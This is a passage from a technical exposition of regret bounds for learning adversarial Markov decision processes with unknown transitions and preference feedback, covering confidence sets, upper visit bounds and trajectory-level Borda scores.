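The empirical kernel is only an estimate, so the learner puts an interval around each of its entries. In epoch k, the half-width of the interval is

βₖ(s, a, s′) = 2√(P̄ₖ(s′ | s, a) ι / n) + 14ι / (3n), with ι = log(TSA/δ).

Here n is one less than the pair's count at the start of the epoch, but at least 1, and δ is an error probability the learner chooses in advance.

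This is a Bernstein-type interval, whose width depends on the variance of the observed frequency. The first term is smaller for rarer next states because their observed frequencies fluctuate less. The second term covers next states so rare that the learner may not have seen them yet.

Suppose that the two-item interface is part of a larger problem with 10 states and three items, so that S = 10 and A = 9. With T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, ι is about 22.9. If the pair (1, 1) has led from "start" to "engaged" in 30% of visits, the intervals are:

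| Visits to (1, 1) | Half-width | Interval for reaching "engaged" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.61 | 0 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.273 | 0.027 to 0.573 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.237 to 0.363 |
| 100,000 | 0.018 | 0.282 to 0.318 |

After 100 visits the half-width exceeds 1, so the interval gives no information. It takes almost 900 visits to rule out a probability of zero. For a next state that never appeared in 10,000 visits, the first term is zero and the second gives an upper limit of about 0.011.

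These intervals are very conservative. The ordinary standard error of a frequency of 0.3 after 10,000 visits is about 0.0046, so the interval extends almost 14 standard errors in each direction. This is partly because the intervals for every state, pair, next state and epoch must all hold at once. Jin and colleagues prove that they do with probability at least 1 − 4δ, which is 96% here. To simplify the formula, they also widen the intervals by dropping a factor of 1 − P̄ under the square root and replacing log(TS²A/δ) with 2 log(TSA/δ), which gives the constants 2 and 14/3.

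The size of the problem has little effect on the width because it appears only inside the logarithm. With the original 3 states and 4 pairs, the half-width after 10,000 visits would be 0.060 instead of 0.063.

### Sets that only shrink

Let Cₖ be the set of all kernels whose entries lie within the intervals of epoch k. The learner could use Cₖ directly, but these sets need not be nested. Suppose 100 more visits follow the 10,000 above, 40 of them lead to "engaged", and another pair then ends the epoch. The interval moves from 0.2369–0.3631 to 0.2381–0.3639, so it now includes values slightly above its old upper end.

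Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore intersect each new set with the previous one:

Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ ∩ Cₖ.

In the example, this leaves 0.2381–0.3631. The first set, P₁, contains every kernel that respects the layers, so the learner begins with no information about the transition probabilities. An intersection can be empty only when some interval does not contain the true probability. If that happens, the learner keeps the previous set so that it always has a nonempty set to work with.

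The sets must shrink because the regret proof requires the minimum that FTRL finds to rise from one episode to the next. If the learner could add new options between episodes, the minimum might fall, and the proof would no longer hold.

The probabilities for each pair must also add up to one, which can tighten an interval further. Suppose the learner has selected (1, 2) 10,000 times and reached "engaged" in 80% of them. The formula gives 0.704–0.896 for "engaged" and 0.146–0.254 for "idle". Since these are the only two next states, the interval for "idle" limits the probability of "engaged" to 0.746–0.854. The learner uses the tightened limits P⁻(s′ | s, a) and P⁺(s′ | s, a), the smallest and largest values that any kernel in the set assigns to the transition.

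### Occupancy measures over triples

With a known kernel, the flow rule q(s′) = Σ q(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) is linear in the occupancy measure over states and pairs. If the kernel is also unknown, the rule multiplies two unknowns, and the constraints are no longer linear. As before, a change of variables removes the product. The extended occupancy measure

x(s, a, s′) = q(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

is the probability that an episode visits s, selects pair a there and then moves to s′. Summing over next states gives back q(s, a), and summing over pairs as well gives q(s).

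The learner chooses among all nonnegative x that satisfy four kinds of linear constraint:

- Start: the entries x(s₀, a, s′) add up to one.
- Flow: at every later nonterminal state s, the total flowing in, Σ x(s⁻, a, s) over previous states s⁻ and pairs a, equals q(s), the total flowing out.
- Intervals: P⁻(s′ | s, a) q(s, a) ≤ x(s, a, s′) ≤ P⁺(s′ | s, a) q(s, a) for every possible transition.
- Minimum exploration: q(s, a) ≥ (ρ/A) q(s) for every state and pair, as in Algorithm 1.

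Any x that satisfies them corresponds to an actual kernel and policy. The learner recovers the policy from q as before, and the kernel by one more division:

P(s′ | s, a) = x(s, a, s′) / q(s, a).

For example, suppose x assigns 0.18 to selecting (1, 1) at "start" and reaching "engaged", and 0.32 to selecting it and reaching "idle". The policy then selects (1, 1) with probability 0.5, and the kernel leads from there to "engaged" with probability 0.18/0.5 = 0.36. This is within the interval for 10,000 visits, although the true probability is 0.3. Where a denominator is zero, the episode never reaches that point, so the learner may use any kernel from the set, or a uniform choice of pairs.

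Conversely, if a kernel is in the confidence set and a policy gives each pair a probability of at least ρ/A, multiplying out their probabilities produces an x that satisfies every constraint. Whenever the intervals hold, the true kernel is in the set, so the learner can choose the true occupancy measure of any such policy, including π_ρ, the version of the best policy in hindsight that makes uniform comparisons with probability ρ.

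Averaging two feasible points gives another feasible point, even if their kernels differ. At each state-action pair, the new kernel is a weighted average of the two old ones, so it stays within the same intervals. The feasible points therefore form a convex set, and FTRL can run over it as it did with a known kernel.

FTRL now chooses a kernel along with a policy, and this makes it optimistic. If the learner has found that engaged users bring lower losses, it can reduce the estimated loss by assuming that (1, 2) leads to "engaged" with probability 0.854 instead of 0.8. With the losses from the earlier example, showing (1, 2) and then (1, 1) appears to give a loss of 0.829 per episode, but the true loss is 0.84. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as optimism in the face of uncertainty. A pair with a wide interval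 can look better than it is, so the learner is more likely to select it, and the visits then narrow the interval.

However, the learner can execute only the policy, while the environment draws next states from the true kernel. The actual visit probabilities therefore differ from the ones FTRL computed.

### The upper visit bound

The learner still needs a number to divide by when it estimates losses. It can't calculate the true visit probability, and the planned one may be too high or too low. The upper visit bound is the largest probability of visiting s that any kernel in the confidence set allows under the policy the learner is about to run:

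uₜ(s) = max q(s; P′, πₜ), taken over all kernels P′ in the set.

The maximum is over kernels only, since the policy is already fixed. If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities, uₜ(s) is at least as large as both the true visit probability and the planned one.

Trying every kernel is impossible, but dynamic programming finds the maximum in one backward pass. Let f(z) be the largest possible probability of reaching the target state s from an earlier state z. In the target's own layer, f is 1 at s and 0 at every other state. In each earlier layer,

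f(z) = Σ πₜ(a | z) · max Σ P′(s′ | z, a) f(s′),

where the first sum runs over pairs, the second over next states, and the maximum over the probabilities allowed for that pair. The value at the start state is uₜ(s). This works because the constraints on one pair's transitions don't restrict those of any other pair, a property that Li and colleagues call rectangularity. The learner can therefore solve a small problem for each pair separately.

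That problem has a greedy solution. Suppose a pair can lead to three next states with these limits:

| Next state | Allowed probability | f | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The learner first gives every state its lower limit, which uses 0.75 of the probability. It then assigns the remaining 0.25 to states in order from highest f to lowest. State C takes 0.10 and reaches its upper limit, and B takes the other 0.15. The result is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.515. Jin and colleagues reach the same answer by starting from the empirical probabilities and moving as much probability as possible from states with low f to states with high f.

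In the interface, suppose a policy shows (1, 1) and (1, 2) equally often on the first screen. After 10,000 visits to each pair, its upper visit bound for "engaged" is 0.5 × 0.363 + 0.5 × 0.854 = 0.608, while the true probability is 0.55. For "idle", the bound is 0.508 and the true probability is 0.45. The two bounds add up to 1.117, although every user ends up in exactly one of the two states. A different kernel achieves the maximum for each state, so the bounds together don't describe any possible environment.

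Dividing by a number that is too large makes an estimated loss too small on average. If the learner observed losses, its estimates at "engaged" would average 0.55/0.608, or about 90%, of the true values. This underestimate is again optimistic, but it depends on the estimates never being negative. In *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025), the learner sees only the total loss of each episode, and its estimator contains negative terms, so substituting the upper visit bound may not produce an underestimate. The Borda loss estimates of Tsuchiya and colleagues are never negative, so they avoid this problem.

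### Regret bounds for observed losses

The construction developed over several papers in which the learner observes numerical losses. In 2012, Neu and colleagues gave the first regret bound for changing losses and an unknown transition kernel. The bound was of order HSA√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and assumed that the learner sees the losses of all states and actions after each episode.

Rosenberg and Mansour improved this to HS√(AT) under the same assumption. They combined occupancy measures over triples with epochs and confidence sets from UCRL-2, an earlier algorithm for problems with fixed losses. Their confidence sets limit the total change across all next states of a pair. The absolute differences from the empirical probabilities may add up to at most

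√(2mι / N(s, a)),

where m is the number of states in the next layer. They left open what happens when the learner observes only the losses of the states and actions it visits. The difficulty was that the usual unbiased estimator requires the visit probability.

In a second paper that year, they divided the observed losses by the planned visit probability instead. This estimate could be too high or too low, and the regret bound grew as T^(3/4). Jin and colleagues divided by an upper bound on the visit probability and recovered the rate HS√(AT), so observing far fewer losses no longer made the bound worse.

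Jin and colleagues also needed the separate interval for each next state. Suppose a pair leads to 50 equally likely next states and the learner has selected it 10,000 times, with ι still about 23. The older sets would allow any one state to gain up to 0.24 in probability, as long as the others lost the same amount in total, while the separate intervals allow a gain of only 0.024. Since the upper visit bound uses a different kernel for each state, these gains add up over all 50 states to about 12 with the older sets and 1.2 with the separate intervals. With the older sets, they could prove only a bound of HS²√(AT), which is worse by a factor of S. The advantage doesn't appear in very small problems, where constants matter more. With two next states, the older sets would give the pair (1, 1) a half-width of 0.048 instead of 0.063.

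No algorithm can guarantee regret below order H√(SAT), even if it sees all the losses. This left a gap of a factor of √S, about 7 for 50 states, and Jin and colleagues posed closing it as an open problem.

### What work in 2026 has improved

Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, close the gap in S when the learner observes only the losses it incurs. They argue that the extra √S comes from using past episodes to judge the current policy, since earlier policies may rarely have visited the states that matter now. Their algorithm waits and uses later episodes:

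1. After running policy πₜ in episode t, the learner keeps updating its policy as usual and treats the losses from episode t as if they had arrived late.
2. It keeps some later trajectories and rejects others, according to how likely πₜ would have been to select the same actions. The transition probabilities cancel out of this calculation, so the learner doesn't need to know them. The trajectories it keeps serve as fresh runs of πₜ.
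3. It counts how many of these runs it takes to visit a given state and action. If πₜ visits them with probability q, the average count is 1/q, which is the factor the loss estimate needs.

Estimating transitions for very rare states and actions would take too long, so the learner skips them and corrects for this with an exploration bonus. The confidence sets affect only a regret term that doesn't grow with T. The regret is of order H^(5/2)√(SAT), which has the best possible dependence on S, A and T but a worse dependence on H than the earlier bound of HS√(AT). It is smaller than the earlier bound only when S is larger than H³, which means more than 125 states for a horizon of 5.

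When the learner sees all losses, Schlisselberg and colleagues have the best dependence on S and H together, as described in the previous section. The leading terms now compare as follows, ignoring logarithms:

| | Learner sees all losses | Learner sees only the losses it incurs |
|---|---|---|
| First bound of order √T | HSA√T (2012) | HS√(AT) (2020) |
| Bound with the best dependence on S | √(H³SAT) (2026) | H^(5/2)√(SAT) (2026) |
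| Lower bound | H√(SAT) | H√(SAT) |

Choosing an occupancy measure means solving one large optimisation problem per episode, with a variable for every triple. Other work reduces this computation through policy optimisation, which updates the action probabilities at each state separately, using estimated Q-functions. Until recently, its regret bound was H times larger when the learner saw only the losses it incurred. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) removed this factor and matched the HS√(AT) bound. Earlier proofs counted the same later losses many times because they bounded the error at each state separately. The new proof avoids this by bounding the errors at all states together. The algorithm still relies on the confidence sets of Jin and colleagues.

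In Li and colleagues' bounds, the regret from learning the transition kernel depends on how much the expected future loss varies between the possible next states. If "engaged" and "idle" users led to the same expected future loss, the learner wouldn't need to know how often (1, 1) leads to each. When the expected future loss does differ between next states, Li and colleagues prove that some regret from learning the kernel is unavoidable, even if the losses never change.

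All these confidence sets require a fixed transition kernel. If users began to respond differently to the first screen, the pooled counts would mix old and new behaviour, and the intervals could exclude the current probabilities. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) allows transitions to change arbitrarily at a few known steps of each episode. With one such step, the regret bound is of order HSA√T. Each further such step directly after it multiplies the bound by √(SA), which is about 71 for 50 states and 100 actions.

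## What does learning the transitions add to the regret?

When the learner observes losses, not knowing the transition kernel increases the regret bound by a factor of √(HS), or about 16 for 50 states and 5 steps. Zimin and Neu's bound for known transitions is of order √(HSAT), while Jin and colleagues' bound for unknown transitions is of order HS√(AT).

With state-wise comparisons, the leading term stays the same. Theorem 8 of Tsuchiya and colleagues shows that the expected regret of their Algorithm 3 is at most of order

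min{HT, (H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + HSK√T + HS⁴K²},

up to logarithmic factors. The T^(2/3) term is the known-transition bound, and the last two terms come from estimating the transitions. Both become negligible as T grows, but except in small problems this takes an enormous number of episodes.

### One episode of Algorithm 3

Algorithm 3 combines Algorithm 1 with the transition confidence set and the upper visit bound:

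1. The learner runs FTRL over all occupancy measures that are consistent with some kernel in the confidence set and give every pair a probability of at least ρ/A at each state. This produces a planned occupancy measure q̃ₜ and a policy πₜ.
2. It computes the upper visit bound uₜ(s) of each state under πₜ.
3. It runs πₜ and estimates Borda scores from the uniform comparisons, as in Algorithm 1.
4. It adds all H observed transitions to its counts, and updates the confidence set if the epoch has ended.

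Only one thing changes in the estimator. Algorithm 1 divides by ρ times the visit probability, which the learner can no longer calculate, so Algorithm 3 divides by ρ times the upper visit bound:

b̂ₜ(s, i) = K · 1[left arm = i] · (o − 1) / (ρ uₜ(s)).

As before, o is 1 if the left arm wins and 0 if it loses, and the estimated loss of a pair is the negative of the average of its two arms' estimates. If the confidence set contained only the true kernel, uₜ(s) would equal the visit probability, and Algorithm 3 would be the same as Algorithm 1.

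Jin and colleagues also add a small constant to the denominator of their estimator, partly to get a bound that holds with high probability. Tsuchiya and colleagues bound the expected regret and don't need the constant.

### Estimates that are too low on average

Let qₜ(s) be the true probability that πₜ visits state s. The learner makes a uniform comparison there with probability ρqₜ(s) but divides by ρuₜ(s), so the average estimate is

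E[b̂ₜ(s, i)] = (qₜ(s) / uₜ(s)) · bₜ(s, i).

For example, suppose a policy almost always shows (1, 1) on the first screen and so reaches "engaged" with probability 0.3. After 10,000 visits to that pair, the upper visit bound is 0.363, and the estimated losses at "engaged" average 0.3/0.363, or about 83%, of their true values. With three arms and ρ = 0.1, an arm that loses a uniform comparison there gets an estimate of −83 instead of −100.

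The interval in this example has an error probability of 0.01. The theorem uses a far smaller error probability, which would raise the upper visit bound to about 0.41 and lower the average estimate to 73% of the true loss.

Within an episode, the losses of all pairs at a state shrink by the same factor. The bias therefore makes the whole state look better compared with states whose visit probabilities the learner knows more precisely, without favouring one pair over another because of their losses at that state.

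Underestimating losses is much safer than overestimating them, because the learner has no control over which states the best policy visits. Suppose the best policy visits some state in every episode, while the learner visits it once in a thousand episodes. If the learner's estimates there averaged twice the true loss, the best policy's estimated loss would be too high by the full true loss at that state in every episode. FTRL might then keep avoiding the state, and the learner would collect little data to correct the mistake.

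Suppose the estimate of the best policy's loss is too low. A learner that does well compared with this estimate does at least as well compared with the policy's true loss, so the error can't add to the regret.

Underestimating the learner's own loss adds only a limited amount to the regret. Suppose a state has a true visit probability of 0.001 and an upper visit bound of 0.02. Its estimated losses average only 5% of the true ones. But FTRL's planned probability of visiting the state is at most 0.02, so the loss is underestimated by at most 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 per episode, which equals the difference between the upper visit bound and the true probability.

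The bias also encourages exploration, because a state looks attractive when the learner is unsure how often it gets there. Jin and colleagues note that this kind of optimism was common in problems with fixed losses, but to their knowledge no one had used it to estimate losses that an adversary chooses.

### Splitting the regret into four parts

As with known transitions, the proof first replaces the best policy π⋆ with π_ρ, its version with uniform comparisons, which adds at most ρH² to the loss per episode (Lemma 7). What remains is the regret against π_ρ, which involves three occupancy measures:

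- qₜ describes what the learner's policy actually does under the true kernel.
- q̃ₜ describes what FTRL planned, under the kernel it assumed.
- q_ρ describes what π_ρ does under the true kernel.

With a known kernel, qₜ and q̃ₜ are the same. Here the regret of one episode splits into

⟨qₜ − q_ρ, ℓₜ⟩ = ⟨qₜ − q̃ₜ, ℓₜ⟩ + ⟨q̃ₜ, ℓₜ − ℓ̂ₜ⟩ + ⟨q̃ₜ − q_ρ, ℓ̂ₜ⟩ + ⟨q_ρ, ℓ̂ₜ − ℓₜ⟩,

where ℓ̂ₜ is the estimated loss. Jin and colleagues use the same split for observed losses.

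| Part | What it measures | Bound on the total over T episodes | Lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨qₜ − q̃ₜ, ℓₜ⟩ | actual against assumed visits | HSK√T + HS⁴K² | 10, 11 and 12 |
| ⟨q̃ₜ, ℓₜ − ℓ̂ₜ⟩ | bias on the learner's own policy | HSK√T + HS⁴K² | 9 and 12 |
| ⟨q̃ₜ − q_ρ, ℓ̂ₜ⟩ | regret of FTRL on the estimated losses | H log(SA)/η + ηSKT/(2ρ) | 6 and 9 |
| ⟨q_ρ, ℓ̂ₜ − ℓₜ⟩ | bias on the comparator | never positive on average | 9 |

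The bounds in the first two rows leave out constants and logarithms.

Part of the regret comes from the difference between the actual visit probabilities and the ones FTRL assumed. In the earlier example, an optimistic FTRL estimated a loss of 0.829 from showing (1, 2) and then (1, 1), but the true loss was 0.84. The difference of 0.011 is regret that FTRL's estimate leaves out. No loss exceeds 1, so this part of the regret is at most the total difference between the actual and assumed visit probabilities.

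**Bias on the learner's own policy.** For the same policy, the upper visit bounds are 0.854 for "engaged" and 0.254 for "idle", while the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The estimated losses therefore average 94% of the true losses at "engaged" and 79% at "idle". The policy's estimated loss averages about 0.797, while its true loss is 0.829, so the bias is 0.032. In general, each state contributes at most uₜ(s) − qₜ(s), for the reason given above. These differences add up to 0.108 here, about three times the actual bias.

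**The FTRL term.** Lemma 6 extends the usual FTRL inequality to sets of options that can shrink over time. It applies as long as the true kernel is in the confidence set, because the comparator then stays among the learner's options. The second moment of a Borda estimate is at most K/(ρuₜ(s)), and FTRL weights it by the planned visit probability, which is at most uₜ(s). Each state therefore adds at most K/ρ per episode, as it does with a known kernel.

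The bias on the comparator can't be positive on average, because the estimated losses are too low on average and q_ρ doesn't depend on the randomness during learning.

All of this assumes that the confidence set contains the true kernel. The proof imposes this condition on the current set at the start of each episode, so whether it holds depends only on the past. Keeping only the runs in which it holds for all T episodes would select runs by their future transitions, which would change the averages that the argument relies on. If a set ever fails to contain the true kernel, the proof counts the largest possible regret, H, for every remaining episode.

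Tsuchiya and colleagues set the error probability δ to 1/(HSA(T + 1))², which keeps the expected regret from failures of the confidence intervals below a constant. For 100 states, 10 arms, 5 steps and a million episodes, δ is about 4 × 10⁻²². Such a small δ widens the intervals only modestly because their width depends only on its logarithm.

### From interval widths to visit probabilities

Two of the four parts depend on how far visit probabilities can be from the truth when the learner uses a wrong kernel from its confidence set. Lemma 10 states that, with high probability, these errors add up over all states and episodes to at most order

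HS√(AT) ι + HS⁴A ι²,

where ι = log(TSA/δ) is the logarithm in the interval widths. The lemma allows a different kernel for every state, as the upper visit bounds require.

Tsuchiya and colleagues adapt this lemma from Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023), in *Best of Both Worlds Policy Optimization*, which treats observed losses and generalises an earlier lemma of Jin and colleagues. The proof traces each error back to the transition where it began. Suppose the learner is at an earlier state z and selects pair a, and the assumed kernel P′ gives the next state w a slightly wrong probability. This affects the visit probability of s to the extent that the learner goes on from w to s. The total error for s is exactly the sum of

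q(z, a) × (P′(w | z, a) − P(w | z, a)) × (probability under P′ of reaching s from w)

over all earlier states z, pairs a and next states w.

The factor q(z, a) explains why the learner doesn't need to explore deliberately to learn transitions. An error at a pair matters only as often as the learner selects the pair, and each selection reduces the error. After n visits, the main part of the interval for a transition with probability 0.3 is 2√(0.3ι/n). The sum over n visits is about 4√(0.3ιn). With ι = 22.9, as in the earlier example, a pair that the learner selects in every one of a million episodes contributes about 10,500. If the learner selects a pair in only 1% of them, its interval ends up ten times as wide, but the pair contributes only about 1,050.

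To get the √T term, consider one layer with Sₕ states, followed by a layer with Sₕ₊₁ states, and ignore constants and logarithms:

1. For a pair with n visits, the errors for all next states add up to at most √(Sₕ₊₁/n).
2. An error can affect the visit probabilities of at most H later layers, which multiplies its effect by at most H.
3. The learner visits the layer T times in total. The sum of errors is largest if it divides these visits equally among the SₕA combinations of state and pair, so that each gets T/(SₕA) visits and contributes H√(Sₕ₊₁T/(SₕA)).
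4. Multiplying by the number of combinations gives H√(SₕSₕ₊₁AT), and adding up all layers gives at most HS√(AT).

Since A = K², this is HSK√T.

These steps use the true probability of reaching s from w, but the assumed kernel may also be wrong about what happens after w. Correcting for this adds products of two errors. Each error shrinks as 1/√n, so their product shrinks as 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically. The total therefore depends only weakly on T but strongly on the number of states. Dann and colleagues bound these products by a factor of HS² for each state s. Summing over all states gives another factor of S, and the SA combinations of state and pair to learn bring the result to HS⁴A = HS⁴K².

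In their proof, the confidence set is updated in every episode, whereas Algorithm 3 updates it only when an epoch ends. Tsuchiya and colleagues check that this difference changes only constants.

### Learning preferences and transitions from the same episodes

The regret from learning preferences and the regret from learning transitions add rather than multiply, because the learner also observes a next state with every comparison and doesn't need separate episodes to learn the transitions. Algorithm 3 uses the same learning rate η and exploration rate ρ as Algorithm 1, so the terms that depend on these rates add up to the same T^(2/3) bound as before.

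The lemma on transition errors holds even though the learner uses past comparison outcomes to choose its policies, which determine the transitions it sees. The lemma requires only that the learner choose each policy before the episode begins, so that it visits each state and selects each pair with the probabilities that the policy and the true kernel imply.

### How many episodes before the extra terms are small?

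Tsuchiya and colleagues describe the two extra terms as lower-order, which is correct as T goes to infinity, but they don't calculate how large T must be for the T^(2/3) term to dominate. The thresholds below are not in the paper. They come from the formula in Theorem 8 with all constants and logarithms left out, so they are only rough orders of magnitude.

All three terms are proportional to H. Dividing the bound by the largest possible regret HT removes the horizon:

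(SK/T)^(1/3) + SK/√T + S⁴K²/T.

The bound says something useful only if this sum is below 1. For 100 states and 10 arms, the terms are:

| Episodes T | T^(2/3) term | √T term | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10⁸ | 0.02 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10¹² | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |

The constant term falls below 1 when T exceeds S⁴K², which is 10¹⁰ here. Until then, the guarantee is no better than the trivial bound HT. An interface with a million episodes a day would take 27 years to reach 10¹⁰ episodes.

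The T^(2/3) term is larger than the √T term once T exceeds (SK)⁴, and larger than the constant term once T exceeds S^5.5 K^2.5. It dominates only when T exceeds both thresholds. The second threshold is higher whenever there are more states than arms. In the example, the thresholds are 10¹² and about 3 × 10¹³ episodes. At a million episodes a day, reaching the second would take more than 80,000 years.

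| States S | Arms K | Bound beats HT after | T^(2/3) term dominates after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 320 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 3 | 90,000 | 5 million |
| 50 | 10 | 6 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹³ |

Including the logarithms would make these thresholds much higher, because the √T term contains a factor of ι and the constant term a factor of ι². With 100 states, 10 arms and 5 steps, ι is above 100 for the relevant values of T. Still ignoring constant factors, the bound then falls below HT only after about 2 × 10¹⁴ episodes, and the T^(2/3) term dominates only after more than 10²³.

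These thresholds describe what the theorem guarantees, not how the algorithm would perform. The constant term may mostly reflect a loose proof, since it comes from crude bounds on products of errors, and Tsuchiya and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise it. Without this term, the thresholds for 100 states and 10 arms would be 10⁶ and 10¹² instead of 10¹⁰ and 3 × 10¹³. All their experiments use known transitions, so there is no measured regret to compare with the bound.

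The √T term may be too large as well. If someone could reduce it to H√(SAT), the standard lower bound for observed losses, and remove the constant term, the T^(2/3) term would dominate once T exceeded SK⁴. For 100 states and 10 arms, that threshold is a million episodes instead of 3 × 10¹³.

In easier problems, learning the transitions may also add less regret than the worst case. In Li and colleagues' bounds for observed losses, it adds regret of order S√(AQ), up to logarithms, where Q measures how much future losses vary between possible next states. Q is at most H²T, which gives the familiar HS√(AT). Its expected value is also at most H times the learner's expected total loss, so learning the transitions adds little regret if the learner's losses are small. This would help less with Borda scores. An arm's score includes a comparison with itself, which it wins only half the time, so the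 score can't exceed 1 − 1/(2K) and even the best pair has a loss of at least 1/(2K) at every step.

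## What changes when whole trajectories are compared?

People who judge a robot's movements or a chatbot's conversations often compare two complete attempts instead of single choices. With trajectory comparisons, the learner runs two policies in each round and receives one bit indicating which of the two resulting sequences of states and actions was preferred. Each policy selects one arm per state, so there are A = K actions instead of K².

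A round takes 2H steps and yields one bit about preferences, whereas state-wise comparisons yield H bits in H steps. Tsuchiya and colleagues also point out that neither kind of feedback directly reduces to the other. One bit about two trajectories isn't enough to tell which of the 2H selections decided the outcome. Knowing which arm a person prefers at every state doesn't determine which trajectory they prefer, because a preference between trajectories need not be a sum of preferences at each step.

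For example, suppose a news app opens with a story on sport or politics, each with probability 1/2, and the learner then chooses the topic of the second story. The second screen is a single state that doesn't record the first topic. The user wants variety, so a trajectory has a score of 1 if the topics differ and 0 if they match. Consider three policies for the second screen:

| Policy | Chance of choosing sport | Average score |
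|---|---|---|
| choose the other topic | 1/2 | 1 |
| toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| repeat the topic | 1/2 | 0 |

All three have the same occupancy measure, so any reward defined on individual states and actions would give them the same total. The best policy also has to remember the first story. Adding the first topic to the state would solve the problem here, but if a preference depends on everything that happened, the learner may need a separate state for every possible history.

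### A Borda score for trajectories

The Borda score of an arm extends naturally to trajectories, although the papers discussed below use other objectives. Let μ be a fixed distribution of opponents, and let W(τ, τ′) be the probability that a person prefers trajectory τ to τ′. The score of τ is

B(τ) = Σ μ(τ′) W(τ, τ′), summed over trajectories τ′.

Since μ is fixed, B(τ) depends only on τ, so it is a reward for the whole trajectory. A policy's score is the average of B(τ) over the trajectories it produces. That average is linear in the trajectory probabilities, but generally not in the occupancy measure. With one start state, four more layers of 10 states each, and 10 actions per state, an occupancy measure has 410 entries, while there can be a billion trajectories.

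Occupancy measures do suffice in one special case, where each trajectory's total reward r(τ) is a sum over steps and W(τ, τ′) = 1/2 + c(r(τ) − r(τ′)) for some constant c. B(τ) then equals c r(τ) plus a constant. The usual logistic model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to total rewards, so W(τ, τ′) = σ(r(τ) − r(τ′)) with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which is not linear in the reward difference.

Suppose trajectories can have total rewards of 0, 1 or 5, and the opponent is equally likely to have any of these:

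| Total reward | Wins against 0 | Wins against 1 | Wins against 5 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.007 | 0.259 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.416 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.825 |

A policy that always earns 1 has a Borda score of 0.416. A policy that earns 5 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0 has a higher mean reward, 1.25, but a lower Borda score, 0.25 × 0.825 + 0.75 × 0.259 = 0.400. Borda scores rank single trajectories in the same order as their rewards, but policies produce trajectories at random, and the policy with the higher average reward can have the lower average score. The risky policy needs a success rate above 20% to have the higher mean reward, and above about 28% to also have the higher Borda score.

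The ranking also depends on the opponents. If they all earned 5, the safe policy would score 0.018 and the risky one 0.130, because only a reward of 5 would have a real chance of winning.

None of the papers discussed here gives a regret bound for Borda scores over trajectories, and Tsuchiya and colleagues leave trajectory comparisons with adversarial preferences to future work. Results on dueling bandits do give crude lower and upper bounds. When H = 1, a trajectory is a single arm, so with arbitrary preferences and uniform opponents, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order A^(1/3)T^(2/3). For longer horizons, the learner could run Dueling-EXP3 with each of the A^S deterministic policies as an arm, and its regret would be of order (A^S)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even with unknown transitions and changing preferences. But 50 states and 10 actions give 10⁵⁰ policies, which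 would make this bound too large to be useful in practice.

### A hidden reward does not settle everything

Most theory on trajectory comparisons assumes that every trajectory has a hidden reward and that the goal is to maximise the mean reward. But a policy with a lower mean reward may win more comparisons. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which people always prefer the trajectory with the higher reward. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, while another always earns 0.01. The first has ten times the mean reward but wins only 10% of comparisons.

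They also prove that policies can form a cycle under such noiseless comparisons. For example, suppose policy A always earns 2, policy B earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 4 otherwise, and policy C earns 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 64%, and C beats A in 60%. The cycle comes entirely from chance in what each policy earns, not from anyone having inconsistent preferences.

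Noise in people's choices is useful because comparisons without it can leave the optimal policy undetermined, as Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. In the earlier example, changing the reward of 5 to 3 would lower the risky policy's mean from 1.25 to 0.75, making the safe policy better. If people always chose the higher reward, the learner would see the same outcomes in both cases. Under the logistic model, the learner can infer the size of the difference from win rates, provided it knows the function that converts reward differences into win rates. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can also remain undetermined if that function is unknown.

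### Regret of order √T when preferences are fixed

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) gave what they believed was the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over possible transitions and rewards, which it updates after each comparison. The guarantee is asymptotic, and Xu and colleagues note that the time before it applies could be exponential in the horizon.

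Pacchiano and colleagues proved a regret bound for a finite number of rounds. They describe each trajectory by d known features, and its score is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Comparisons follow the logistic model. Features may describe the whole trajectory, such as whether two stories covered different topics, so the best policy may depend on the history. Regret is the best policy's mean score minus the average of the two compared policies' mean scores.

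They also define a regret based on preferences and show that it agrees with the first up to constants, if the features and weights are suitably bounded. But here the chance that one policy beats another is defined as σ applied to the difference in their mean scores. In the earlier example, this definition gives the risky policy a 56% chance of beating the safe one, but if a person compared one trajectory from each, the risky policy would win only 45% of the time.

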